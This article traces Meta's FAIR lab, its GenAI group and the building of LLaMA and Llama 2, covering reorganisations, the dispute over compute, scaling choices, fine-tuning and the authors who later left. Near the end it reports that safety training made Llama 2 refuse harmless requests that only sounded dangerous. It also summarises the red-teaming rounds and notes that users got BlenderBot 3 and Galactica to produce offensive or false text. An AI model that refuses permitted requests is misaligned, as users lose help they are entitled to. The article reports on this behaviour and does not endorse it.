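# FAIR, GenAI and the origins of Meta's Llama models

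## What were FAIR and GenAI?

Llama is a series of large language models, AI systems that produce text, from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A small group at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, most of them in Paris, built the first model, LLaMA, which appeared in February 2023. GenAI, a product group that Meta formed that same month, built later models. Much of what outsiders know about the move from FAIR to GenAI comes from people who took part and spoke about it afterwards, sometimes years later and sometimes anonymously.

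### A research laboratory inside Facebook

Facebook announced the laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), in December 2013. The name later changed to Fundamental AI Research, which kept the initials. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) described the plan as a partnership with New York University, led by Yann LeCun, a professor there. LeCun had become known at Bell Labs for the convolutional network, a design that lets a computer learn to recognise images. Banks used it to read cheques.

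Facebook had no research laboratory before FAIR. Its engineers worked on projects with deadlines of six months or less, according to *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018). Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wrote that for his first five years there he had refused to create one. By 2013 he had decided that AI would matter too much to the company's future to keep refusing.

There are two accounts of what LeCun asked for before he joined, and they concern different things. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science shortly after his appointment, LeCun said he had negotiated where he would live and work. He told Schroepfer that he was happy at the university and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other candidates. He told Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, the same thing by telephone. After he and Zuckerberg met in California,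 they agreed that LeCun would keep a part-time post at the university and run the laboratory from an office up the street.

The other account, reported by Goldman (2024) in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, is about openness. LeCun recalled that his first question was whether Facebook would open-source its work, that is, publish its code for anyone to use. He remembered telling Zuckerberg, "Nobody has a monopoly on good ideas," and Zuckerberg replying that the company already open-sourced its platform software. The exact words rest on LeCun's memory of 2013. He told the story eleven years later, when open release had become Meta's selling point in AI, and he did not mention the exchange in the NYU interview. But his account is consistent with The Next Web (2020), which reported, well before Llama, that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" in organising the laboratory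 and built it around open research from the start.

The laboratory's practice is much better documented. By its fifth anniversary it had sites in eight cities and had released a long list of papers, data sets and free software. The best known is PyTorch, a set of programming tools for building neural networks, which a handful of FAIR researchers started and AI developers around the world then adopted. Publishing in this way also helps competitors, who read the papers too, but LeCun thought a laboratory that collaborates with outsiders gets back more than it gives away.

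A product group has to ship features by set dates, so a project that yields an interesting negative result has failed. Research managers, by contrast, have to expect such results. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR by 2023, wrote in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that for every breakthrough, hundreds of explored ideas come to nothing, and she counted the freedom to explore among the laboratory's main assets.

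FAIR's work also went into Facebook's translation and text-sorting systems, and the company limited how open it could be. Ross Taylor co-founded Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with their software, and joined Meta when it bought the site in 2019. He told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that his team had wanted to host other people's models as well. Leadership objected that hosting might expose Facebook to legal risk, and the plan did not go ahead.

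### Who ran FAIR after LeCun

LeCun stopped running FAIR around the turn of 2018 and became Facebook's chief AI scientist. In January 2018 the company hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, to oversee all its AI work. Quartz reported that Pesenti was succeeding LeCun as head of the laboratory. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* disputed this, saying that Pesenti's post was a new one above FAIR and that the laboratory's management had already changed some months earlier. Sources also differ on when LeCun's directorship ended, with Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* giving 2017 and the Associated Press (2025) giving 2018. The accounts agree that Pesenti had charge of the whole AI organisation and that LeCun no longer managed the laboratory.

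He seems to have been glad of it. He told Quartz at the time that he was happy to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers. *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* quotes him as saying more bluntly in January 2026, after he had left Meta, "I kind of hated being a director."

As chief AI scientist, LeCun kept control of FAIR's research direction while Pesenti took over day-to-day operations, according to Quartz. LeCun also advised on strategy and spoke publicly for the company's AI work, but he did not have a manager's authority over staff. A Facebook spokesman said that several of FAIR's leaders would report to Pesenti, according to the South China Morning Post. LeCun himself also reported to Pesenti. He could argue for a line of research, but someone else ran the teams that would carry it out. His title alone therefore does not show that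 he was responsible for any particular Meta model.

Less famous people took over the management of FAIR itself. Elevate's undated profile *Joelle Pineau* lists Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, as co-managing director. In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, named Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun as leaders of the laboratory. According to the Associated Press, Pineau began directing the research division in 2023.

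That June 2022 announcement (Meta, 2022) also moved FAIR to the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Pesenti had concluded that a central AI organisation was too far from the products it was meant to improve, and Meta distributed most of the organisation's teams among the product groups. Pesenti left. Andrew Bosworth signed the announcement as chief technology officer, but he also had an interest in the change because he had run Reality Labs from 2017 (Ball, *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*). Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) interpreted the change as a wish to keep machine learning from being confined to research units.

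Bosworth promised that FAIR's mission would stay the same. Still, its placement in the headset division, eight months before it produced LLaMA, is a useful clue to Meta's priorities in 2022. Zuckerberg was focused on the metaverse, his project for shared virtual worlds, and Goldman found no big plans at Meta in those years for a consumer chatbot.

### GenAI

Meta formed GenAI in February 2023 with staff from across the company, including FAIR. Its head was Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had come to Meta from Apple in 2020 and had worked on the metaverse. He told Goldman that his job was to build state-of-the-art models and put them "in product at record speed." Meta broke up the group in 2025.

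### Weights, tokens and other terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training text by the number of tokens in it. Given a series of tokens, the model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate which token is likely to come next. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous quantity of text. The weights are the parameters' values when training ends. Training takes compute, meaning time on large numbers of specialised processors, and laboratories always have less of it than their researchers want.

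The result is a base model. Developers can train it on much of the public internet because the next word serves as the right answer, so no one has to label the text by hand. Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher in Paris who worked on Galactica and Llama 2, explained on Super Data Science's *SDS 713* (2023) that a model acquires its abilities at this stage but that they are then hard to access. A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems.

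Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. One method is to train the model on good answers written by people. Another is to have it produce several answers to the same request, ask a person which is better, and train it to produce the preferred kind, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scialom stressed that comparing two answers takes a person far less time than writing one. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a base model, so a good base model is valuable to people who could not afford to train one themselves.

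They can use it only if they can get the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, block some requests and cut off a customer. If it publishes them as open weights, anyone can download the file, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it for their own purposes, including ones the company dislikes. The licence usually carries conditions, but the company has no practical way to take the file back.

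Meta calls such releases "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that coined the term, objects to this use of it, and in October 2024 accused Meta of confusing users. Goldman explains that Llama's licences contain restrictions that traditional open-source software does not, and that Meta withholds the training data. "Open weights" is more precise. Soumith Chintala, a creator of PyTorch and an advocate of openness at Meta, said on Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust* that nobody really knows what "source" means when a company releases a set of weights.

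### Meta's language models before LLaMA

Before LLaMA, Meta announced another large language model, OPT-175B, in May 2022. It was a base model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, and Meta offered it to researchers on request for non-commercial use. Meta also released the team's training logs, which recorded what had gone wrong during the run and how the engineers had responded. Chintala was proudest of the logs. He recalled that other developers had said training at this scale was complex, but none had published in detail why.

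The model was a disappointment, and Chintala's explanation was that "we probably didn't train it for long enough." He called the mistake obvious in retrospect, but admitted that he could not remember the details of the training plan. The Paris group that competed with the OPT team for compute would go on to train smaller models on far more text.

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for users in the United States. Its largest version was OPT-175B, fine-tuned for conversation and able to search the web. Reporters soon got it to insult Zuckerberg and repeat false claims about the 2020 presidential election, but Meta left the demonstration online.

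Galactica came three months later and did not last as long. Taylor led the research with a team of seven or eight people. Their idea, which grew out of Papers with Code, was that a model trained on scientific text might organise knowledge better than a search engine. A researcher would ask it for the best result on some test, or for a suitable reference, instead of hunting through papers. The team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific writing, to build the model into the editor to help authors. They also trained it on chemical formulae and protein sequences, and Taylor was struck by how well it could describe in plain English what a protein does.

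FAIR released the model openly in November 2022, with a public demonstration. Scientists who tried it were appalled. It cited papers that did not exist, and users got it to write scholarly-sounding text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Goldman quotes one critic who called it "the most dangerous thing Meta's made yet." Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Twelve days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which similarly made things up, but the public loved it. Meta's experience with the demonstration made it more cautious when it later released LLaMA.

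Scialom thought Galactica's launch went badly because of how the team presented the model. He said they had offered a base model as something that could answer questions. The webpage had also claimed that it could write a paper, which he could see would strike working scientists as an overclaim. He thought Galactica would have worked very well if it had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Taylor doubted that a better model would have helped, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 election and were not going to give it the benefit of the doubt. He did concede that the team had made one technical error in the demonstration, which was to raise a setting that makes the output more varied. This improved the prose but made the citations worse.

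They also differ on the reasons for the withdrawal. Scialom attributed it to the noise on Twitter. Taylor hinted at other reasons, which he said would astonish people but which he might not be free to discuss. He has not said what they were, so his hint is weak evidence.

Taylor said his small team risked a public demonstration because they wanted to be ahead of OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 people and no other business, and because it was the quickest way to learn what users would ask. They could not count on much more support from the company, because before ChatGPT "it wasn't a company priority to work on LLMs at all." This is one participant's recollection, and he had reason to feel that his project had deserved better. Someone at Meta must also have approved a great deal of compute for language models, because training a model the size of OPT-175B required it. But Taylor's account is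 consistent with what Goldman reports of Zuckerberg's preoccupations in 2022 and with FAIR's place in the headset division. Several groups of researchers at Meta were building language models that year, but the company had no plan for a product that would use them.

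## How did a small FAIR team in Paris come to build LLaMA?

The paper that introduced LLaMA had fourteen authors. In alphabetical order, they were Faisal Azhar, Naman Goyal, Edouard Grave, Eric Hambro, Gautier Izacard, Armand Joulin, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Timothée Lacroix, Guillaume Lample, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet, Aurélien Rodriguez, Baptiste Rozière and Hugo Touvron. Yann LeCun was neither an author nor among the colleagues thanked in it.

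*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the team's affiliation only as "Meta AI", so the evidence that they worked in Paris comes from other people. Scialom told Latent Space in July 2024 that "my friends from Paris office created Llama1." He was not one of the paper's fourteen authors, but he worked on Llama 2 with two of them, Touvron and Lample. McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, a summary of a September 2023 news story, also places the team in Paris.

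According to Scialom, Touvron and Lample had both done their doctorates inside Meta, in a French programme that splits a PhD between a company and a university. Lample is the last author of the LLaMA paper, a position that in this field often goes to the senior researcher. *The Challenge of Building LLMs* (2023), the investment firm Lightspeed's report on a panel discussion in Paris, describes him as LLaMA's lead researcher.

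### From theorem proving to language models

Six of the fourteen LLaMA authors had already worked together on a program that proves mathematical theorems. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) had eight authors, and all six from Meta (Lample, Lachaux, Lavril, Martinet, Rodriguez and Lacroix) went on to work on LLaMA.

Their program worked with formal systems such as Lean and Metamath, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model proposed a step, and the formal system either rejected it or returned the smaller statements that remained to be proved. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to be provable, so the search could concentrate on the promising ones. The researchers then trained the models on the program's own searches, which raised the share of unseen Metamath theorems it could prove from 65.4%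 to 82.6%. Few people write formal proofs, so there was little text to train on.

Lample seems to have come to LLaMA from this problem. According to rootavish's *Notes on "Mistral 7B's secrets" talk by Lample* (2023), he said that the team had been trying to solve mathematical problems, and that they found it limiting to have access to Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, only through OpenAI's online interface. These are a listener's brief notes, not a transcript, but they fit with Lample's own account in Latent Space's *Mistral* (2026). He said there that he and his colleagues had started working on reasoning too early, before large language models, and that this was especially hard with formal systems because there was so little data. He did not mention LLaMA in that connection.

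Scialom remembered another aim, which was partly to reproduce Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Both recollections may be right, since a group that wanted a strong model for mathematics could well have begun by copying the best published method. The author lists show that much of the theorem-proving group moved to LLaMA together, but not why. That move also doesn't account for eight of LLaMA's authors, including Touvron.

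### Fewer parameters, more text

DeepMind's researchers had studied how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. In 2022, they concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that the number of training tokens should double when the number of parameters doubles. Touvron and colleagues cited DeepMind's recommendation to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

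The LLaMA team objected that DeepMind's rule counts only the cost of training. A developer trains a model once, but everyone who uses it afterwards pays to run it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. If a small model keeps improving as it trains on more text, it can be worth training it well past the point DeepMind recommended. The team found that its smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens, about seven times the amount DeepMind's rule gives for a model of that size.

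| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

The largest model, LLaMA-65B, hardly departs from DeepMind's advice. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and LLaMA-65B nearly matched it in size and amount of training text, which supports Scialom's recollection. The bet on long training applied to the smaller models.

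### The Chinchilla trap

As a rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations in training is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training LLaMA-13B took about 7.8 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens). The same calculation for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, gives 3.15 × 10²³, or four times as many. The difference is larger when the models generate text. Each token then takes only two operations per parameter, or about 26 billion for LLaMA-13B and 350 billion for GPT-3, so LLaMA-13B needs roughly a thirteenth of the computation.

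If the team had used LLaMA-13B's training compute as DeepMind recommended, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have trained a model with about 25 billion parameters on about 510 billion tokens. That model would probably have scored a little higher, but each use would have taken about twice as much compute.

Scialom calls this the "Chinchilla trap". He thought DeepMind's rule was right for a developer who wants the best score in a paper from a given training budget, but believed LLaMA's developers had given up some performance on paper because "they prefer to create the best artifact that will be used by the community." Lample also used the phrase "Chinchilla trap", according to rootavish.

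Touvron and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they wanted good performance at various running costs, and that LLaMA-13B would help "democratize" the study of language models because it could run on a single graphics processor. This suggests that Scialom's account was not just hindsight, although he gave it in 2024, when Llama's popularity with outside developers was well known. His description suits the three smaller models better than LLaMA-65B, for which the team gave up very little.

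### The text and the transformer

Wikipedia's twenty largest language editions contain about 27 billion tokens of text, and Lample said in his talk that the team needed fifty times more. Most of it had to come from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67% of the training mixture, and C4, a version of the same archive that Google's researchers had cleaned differently, supplied another 15%. Wikipedia, books and code from GitHub made up 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange 2%.

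The team removed repeated lines and non-English pages from its Common Crawl text. It also trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages that did not resemble the references. For code, it kept only projects under permissive licences. It trained the model on most of the text once, and on the books and Wikipedia about twice.

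Touvron and colleagues stressed that they had used only publicly available data, which made the work "compatible with open-sourcing". By "publicly available" they meant that others could obtain the data, not that its writers had given permission. One of their two book collections, Project Gutenberg, holds books in the public domain. They described the other, Books3, only as part of a publicly available dataset.

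LLaMA's design was conventional. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network that nearly all large language models use, with three changes that the team took from other people's models:

- Each layer rescales the numbers that come into it, where the original transformer rescaled those going out. This makes training more stable. The team took the idea from GPT-3.
- A function called SwiGLU replaces ReLU, the simple rule that turns negative values into zero inside each layer. Google's PaLM had used SwiGLU, and it improved performance.
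- The original transformer marks each token's position once, at the start. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, which encode position in every layer by rotating the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. These came from GPT-Neo, an open model.

None of this was new, and in rootavish's notes, Lample described the work as simple in concept but hard as engineering. To save time and memory, the team wrote by hand some of the calculations that PyTorch normally performs automatically. Faulty processors sometimes returned wrong results without warning. Buteau recounts in *Lessons from Guillaume Lample*, a digest of Lample's interviews, that the team chose a numerical precision that had looked safe in small tests. In a larger run, the model's errors began to rise after about two weeks.

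LLaMA-65B trained for about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors. Touvron and colleagues estimated that the whole project used 2,048 processors for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs of the four models used 777 megawatt-hours, less than a third of the total. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments and failed runs.

The paper came out in late February 2023, so the team must have started its five months on the processors by about the end of September 2022. Its copies of Wikipedia date from June to August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, so LLaMA did not begin as Meta's answer to it, although ChatGPT may have affected how quickly Meta finished and released LLaMA.

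### Results

Touvron and colleagues tested the models on 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. The main result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most of them with less than a tenth of the parameters. On common-sense reasoning, it scored higher on five of the seven tests for which GPT-3 had a score. Its lead on those five ranged from 17.6 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1% against 60.5%), to 0.3 points on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a sensible continuation of a passage (79.2% against 78.9%).

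The tiny margins mean little, because the team took its rivals' common-sense scores from the papers that reported them, and laboratories run the same test in slightly different ways. Lample pointed out in his talk that noise of one to five percentage points is a serious problem when the difference between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B is the same size. But the broader result does not depend on any single test, because LLaMA-13B matched or beat a far larger model across common sense, reading and general knowledge.

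LLaMA-65B performed about as well as Chinchilla and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. It beat Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests for which Chinchilla had a score, and PaLM on five of seven. But it scored 63.4% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, below Chinchilla's 67.5% and PaLM's 69.3%. The team thought this might be because they had trained LLaMA on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while its rivals were trained on up to two terabytes of books. In a single experiment, a short round of fine-tuning on instructions raised the MMLU score to 68.9%.

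LLaMA was not especially good at mathematics, though the project may have started from it. On MATH, a set of problems from school competitions and courses, LLaMA-65B solved 10.6%, slightly more than PaLM. A similarly sized model from Google's Minerva family, which was PaLM trained further on mathematical text, solved 27.6%. Touvron and colleagues wrote that LLaMA-65B outperformed this Minerva model on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, but it did so only when each model answered every problem many times and its most common answer counted. With one answer per problem, Minerva led by 52.4% to 50.9%.

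### Bias, toxicity and truthfulness

The team also tested the models for harmful output, but warned that its tests were not enough to show the full risks. It had the models complete about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic service to score the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model was the most toxic, averaging 0.128 against 0.106 for the smallest. Asking for a polite and respectful completion lowered the smallest model's score to 0.081 but raised the largest model's to 0.141.

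CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, and a score of 50 means no preference. LLaMA-65B scored 66.6, compared with 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT-175B. LLaMA did worse than both on religion, scoring 79.0, and the team attributed this to the web pages in the model's training data.

In another test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people's jobs. LLaMA-65B was right 72.1% of the time with "his", "him" and "he", and 63.3% of the time when those pronouns went against the usual gender for the occupation, as with a male nurse. With "her" and "she", accuracy fell from 78.8% to 75.0%. The model evidently relied partly on which jobs men and women usually do.

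The last test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that tend to elicit false answers. LLaMA-65B answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues still called the rate low and concluded that the model was likely to make things up. Three months earlier, Meta had withdrawn its Galactica demonstration after scientists complained that Galactica made things up.

### The dispute over compute

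Other groups at FAIR also needed thousands of processors, and Meta as a whole was short of them. According to a September 2022 internal memo described in *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (Paul, Hu and colleagues, 2023), Zuckerberg had spent five hours reviewing the company's AI computing capacity with his senior staff. LLaMA's five months of heavy processor use began around that time.

In September 2023 Kalley Huang and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan of The Information, a technology news site, reported that researchers had fought over this capacity. They wrote that many of the people who worked on Llama had left the company embittered by a battle with a team building a rival model. The article's opening paragraphs, which a reader posted on Slashdot as *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023), attribute this to unnamed "people with direct knowledge of the matter".

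The rival model was OPT, whose developers were mostly in the United States. According to McKay's summary, the Paris researchers believed that a smaller, more efficient model could compete with larger ones, and felt they were getting too little compute compared with the OPT team. The dispute went up through several levels of management, but the resentment continued. Antoine Bordes, who headed FAIR's Paris laboratory and had been one of the three FAIR leaders Meta named in June 2022, resigned a week before LLaMA's release. According to the summary, he was overworked and worn out by keeping California hours. His departure deepened the division between the two groups, and people left both.

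Joelle Pineau, by then the head of FAIR, told The Information on the record that a group of leaders from different parts of the business decided roughly once a month who would get compute. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others, but did not say that the Paris team had received less than its share. Her account is the best evidence that there was a dispute, since she had no reason to invent one.

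The Paris team had a grievance over compute, but by the end it had plenty. Touvron and colleagues calculated that training OPT-175B had taken about 809,000 processor-hours, while LLaMA-65B took over a million. They had 2,048 processors for five months. The team may still have had to wait or fight for compute while the OPT team had priority. Despite the rivalry, Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, two of OPT's developers, helped with removing duplicates from LLaMA's training data, and Touvron and colleagues thanked them in the paper.

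The unnamed sources may also have exaggerated how many people had left. They said more than half of LLaMA's fourteen authors had gone, but a Slashdot reader who looked them up on LinkedIn that day found that only four had. By May 2025, Business Insider counted three still at Meta.

Meta eventually chose between the two projects. It abandoned OPT, McKay writes, and put members of both teams to work on Llama 2.

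## How did Llama pass to GenAI, and what was left for FAIR?

On 27 February 2023, three days after Meta released LLaMA, Zuckerberg announced "a new top-level product group" for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video. Al-Dahle would lead it and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) quoted Zuckerberg's plans, all for products: chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, filters and advertising formats on Instagram, and eventually "AI personas that can help people in a variety of ways." Researchers with longer-term projects would stay outside the group and keep publishing.

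Zuckerberg decided to reorganise parts of Meta before LLaMA came out. The New York Times (2023) described a meeting in late January at which he told executives about the plan, which would move hundreds of employees. He also wanted to release something quickly, and the Paris researchers had a model ready, then called Genesis, which Meta renamed LLaMA. LLaMA's popularity therefore can't be why Meta created GenAI, since hardly anyone outside the company had seen the model when Zuckerberg made the decision.

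The group started with dozens of employees from teams scattered around the company, according to *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (Barinka, 2023), so it was smaller at first than "hundreds" suggests.

### Who built which Llama

In late November 2025, LeCun gave his own account in a post on X. According to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025), he wrote that a small FAIR team in Paris had built Llama 1, that GenAI had built Llama 2, 3 and 4, and that he had worked on none of them, though he had pushed for Llama 2's open release. This is a news site's paraphrase of a post written nearly three years after the events. LeCun also had some reason to distance himself from the series, since he was about to leave Meta and the latest Llama had gone badly.

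Documents from 2023 support his account of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives its authors' affiliation as "GenAI, Meta" and thanks Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri as the group's executives. It has 68 authors, compared with 14 for LLaMA. Six people worked on both papers: Touvron, Goyal, Lachaux, Lavril, Martinet and Rodriguez. *Llama 2* also thanks Joulin, Grave, Lample and Lacroix as "members of the original Llama team who helped get this work started," so ten of the original 14 had some part in Llama 2. LeCun is neither an author nor among the people thanked.

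Galactica supplied even more of Llama 2's authors. Eight of the nine people who wrote it worked on Llama 2, including Taylor and Scialom. Llama 2's two corresponding authors were Touvron, from LLaMA, and Scialom, from Galactica. Goyal had been an author of both OPT and LLaMA.

Scialom told Latent Space in 2024 how the projects joined. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta's leaders wanted a competitor as soon as possible, and for a month or two the Galactica researchers were unsure what to do. They were working on Galactica Instruct, a version that would follow requests such as swapping two columns in a table. It was Meta's first project to collect human ratings for reinforcement learning, but Meta never released it because of the backlash against Galactica. Then, Scialom said, "we started from Llama1" and worked mainly with Lample on a model that follows instructions.

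GenAI trained new base models for Llama 2 from scratch, so LeCun can't have meant that it was LLaMA with fine-tuning on top. The training method and some of the people carried over. The work with Lample can't have lasted long, and it may have begun before GenAI existed, because Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* dates his departure to early 2023. LeCun is right that GenAI produced Llama 2, but FAIR researchers seem to have started it.

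There is less evidence for Llama 3 and 4, but it is consistent with his account. Scialom led the fine-tuning of both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and in 2025 Al-Dahle helped lead the unit that the Llama models belonged to.

### What GenAI added in Llama 2

The new base models were a moderate step up from LLaMA. GenAI trained them on 2 trillion tokens, up from 1.4 trillion for the largest LLaMA models, and doubled the length of text they could take in at once to 4,096 tokens. Training them all took 3.3 million processor-hours, nearly twice LLaMA's total. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the largest new model scored 68.9%, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA model and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

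Goldman wrote that the undisclosed training data included material from Facebook and Instagram, but Touvron and colleagues stated in 2023 that they had used no data from Meta's products or services. The developers' explicit denial is the better evidence.

Most of the new work went into Llama 2-Chat, the fine-tuned version. Scialom recalled that companies with chatbots had published the basic method but few of the details, so GenAI had to work out for itself, for example, whether it needed a hundred thousand human annotations or ten million.

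The team began with example answers. It set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because many were poor or too alike, and paid vendors to write better ones. It stopped after collecting 27,540. When team members compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own, the model's were often as good, so the team decided to put more of the annotation effort into comparing answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. The team collected these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356, for a total of 1,418,091. It used the latest models each time because judgments of an old model's answers are a poor guide to a new one's.

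The comparisons served to train reward models, which score an answer as a human rater might. A reward model starts as a copy of the chat model, but its output is a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts it to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer the annotator chose, y_r the one they rejected, and r the score. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by well over the margin m. In one version, the team set m to 3 when the annotator had found the chosen answer "significantly better" and to 0 for near-ties, so that the scores would be further apart when the preference was clear.

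GenAI trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed bomb-making instructions may be helpful to a user who asked for them, but they are unsafe. On pairs of answers that annotators had compared for helpfulness, the helpfulness model matched their choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are low partly because many of the pairs were close. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly safer, the safety model matched their choice 94.3% of the time.

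To improve the chat model, the team had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, then trained both that model and the smaller ones on the answer with the highest reward. The third of five versions was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Adding the best answers from earlier versions fixed this. For the last version, the team also used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that updates the model as it generates and scores new answers.

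More than 350 people then tried to draw unacceptable answers from the models, an exercise known as red-teaming. They included employees, contractors and outside vendors, with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew such an answer from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. These tests covered only English answers. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version because the team lacked time to red-team it sufficiently.

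The more safety training the models received, the more harmless requests they refused. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that the team had chosen because they only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### The authors leave

By the time Llama 2 came out in July 2023, half of LLaMA's authors had left Meta. Lachaux and Lavril, who co-wrote both papers, left that June. The dates below come from Business Insider, which took them from LinkedIn profiles in May 2025.

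| LLaMA author | Left Meta | Credit on Llama 2 | Employer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Lample | Early 2023 | Thanked | Mistral |
| Edouard Grave | February 2023 | Thanked | Kyutai |
| Gautier Izacard | March 2023 | None | Microsoft AI |
| Armand Joulin | May 2023 | Thanked | Google DeepMind |
| Timothée Lacroix | June 2023 | Thanked | Mistral |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | June 2023 | Author | Mistral |
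| Thibaut Lavril | June 2023 | Author | Mistral |
| Eric Hambro | November 2023 | None | Anthropic |
| Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 | Author | Cohere |
| Baptiste Rozière | August 2024 | None | Mistral |
| Naman Goyal | February 2025 | Author | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Hugo Touvron | Still there | Author | Meta |
| Xavier Martinet | Still there | Author | Meta |
| Faisal Azhar | Still there | None | Meta |

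Lample and Lacroix co-founded Mistral, a Paris company whose open-weight models compete with Llama. Three of their LLaMA co-authors joined them.

These dates mostly reconcile the counts that newspapers gave at the time. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal counted six of the fourteen gone, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of its article. Three people left that month, so six would have been right for part of it. The Information's "more than half" in September was too high by one, unless its sources were counting Hambro, who left in November. The Slashdot reader who found only four departures on LinkedIn that day probably saw outdated profiles.

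The dates alone don't show how many people left because of the compute dispute. Employees told the Wall Street Journal that conflicting priorities and caution after earlier controversies had slowed Meta's progress. A researcher who had just built a leading model on a modest scale could also now raise money to build another.

### January 2024: a new boss for FAIR

GenAI reported to Cox, while FAIR was still under Bosworth in the headset division. On 17 January 2024 Cox told employees that FAIR would move to the product organisation. Pineau and LeCun would report to him, as Al-Dahle already did.

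Heath published part of Cox's memo in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. Cox expected a more coherent plan for research, with Llama as "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the mental work a person can. He also wanted a single process for getting new research past the company's legal, policy and brand concerns. These changes partly reversed the 2022 reorganisation, which had scattered Meta's AI teams.

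Zuckerberg told Heath that the idea had come from Bosworth, who thought it wasteful for Cox and himself to keep settling questions between the two groups. Zuckerberg played down what FAIR would lose, saying that as far as he knew, its leaders had not even attended Bosworth's staff meetings.

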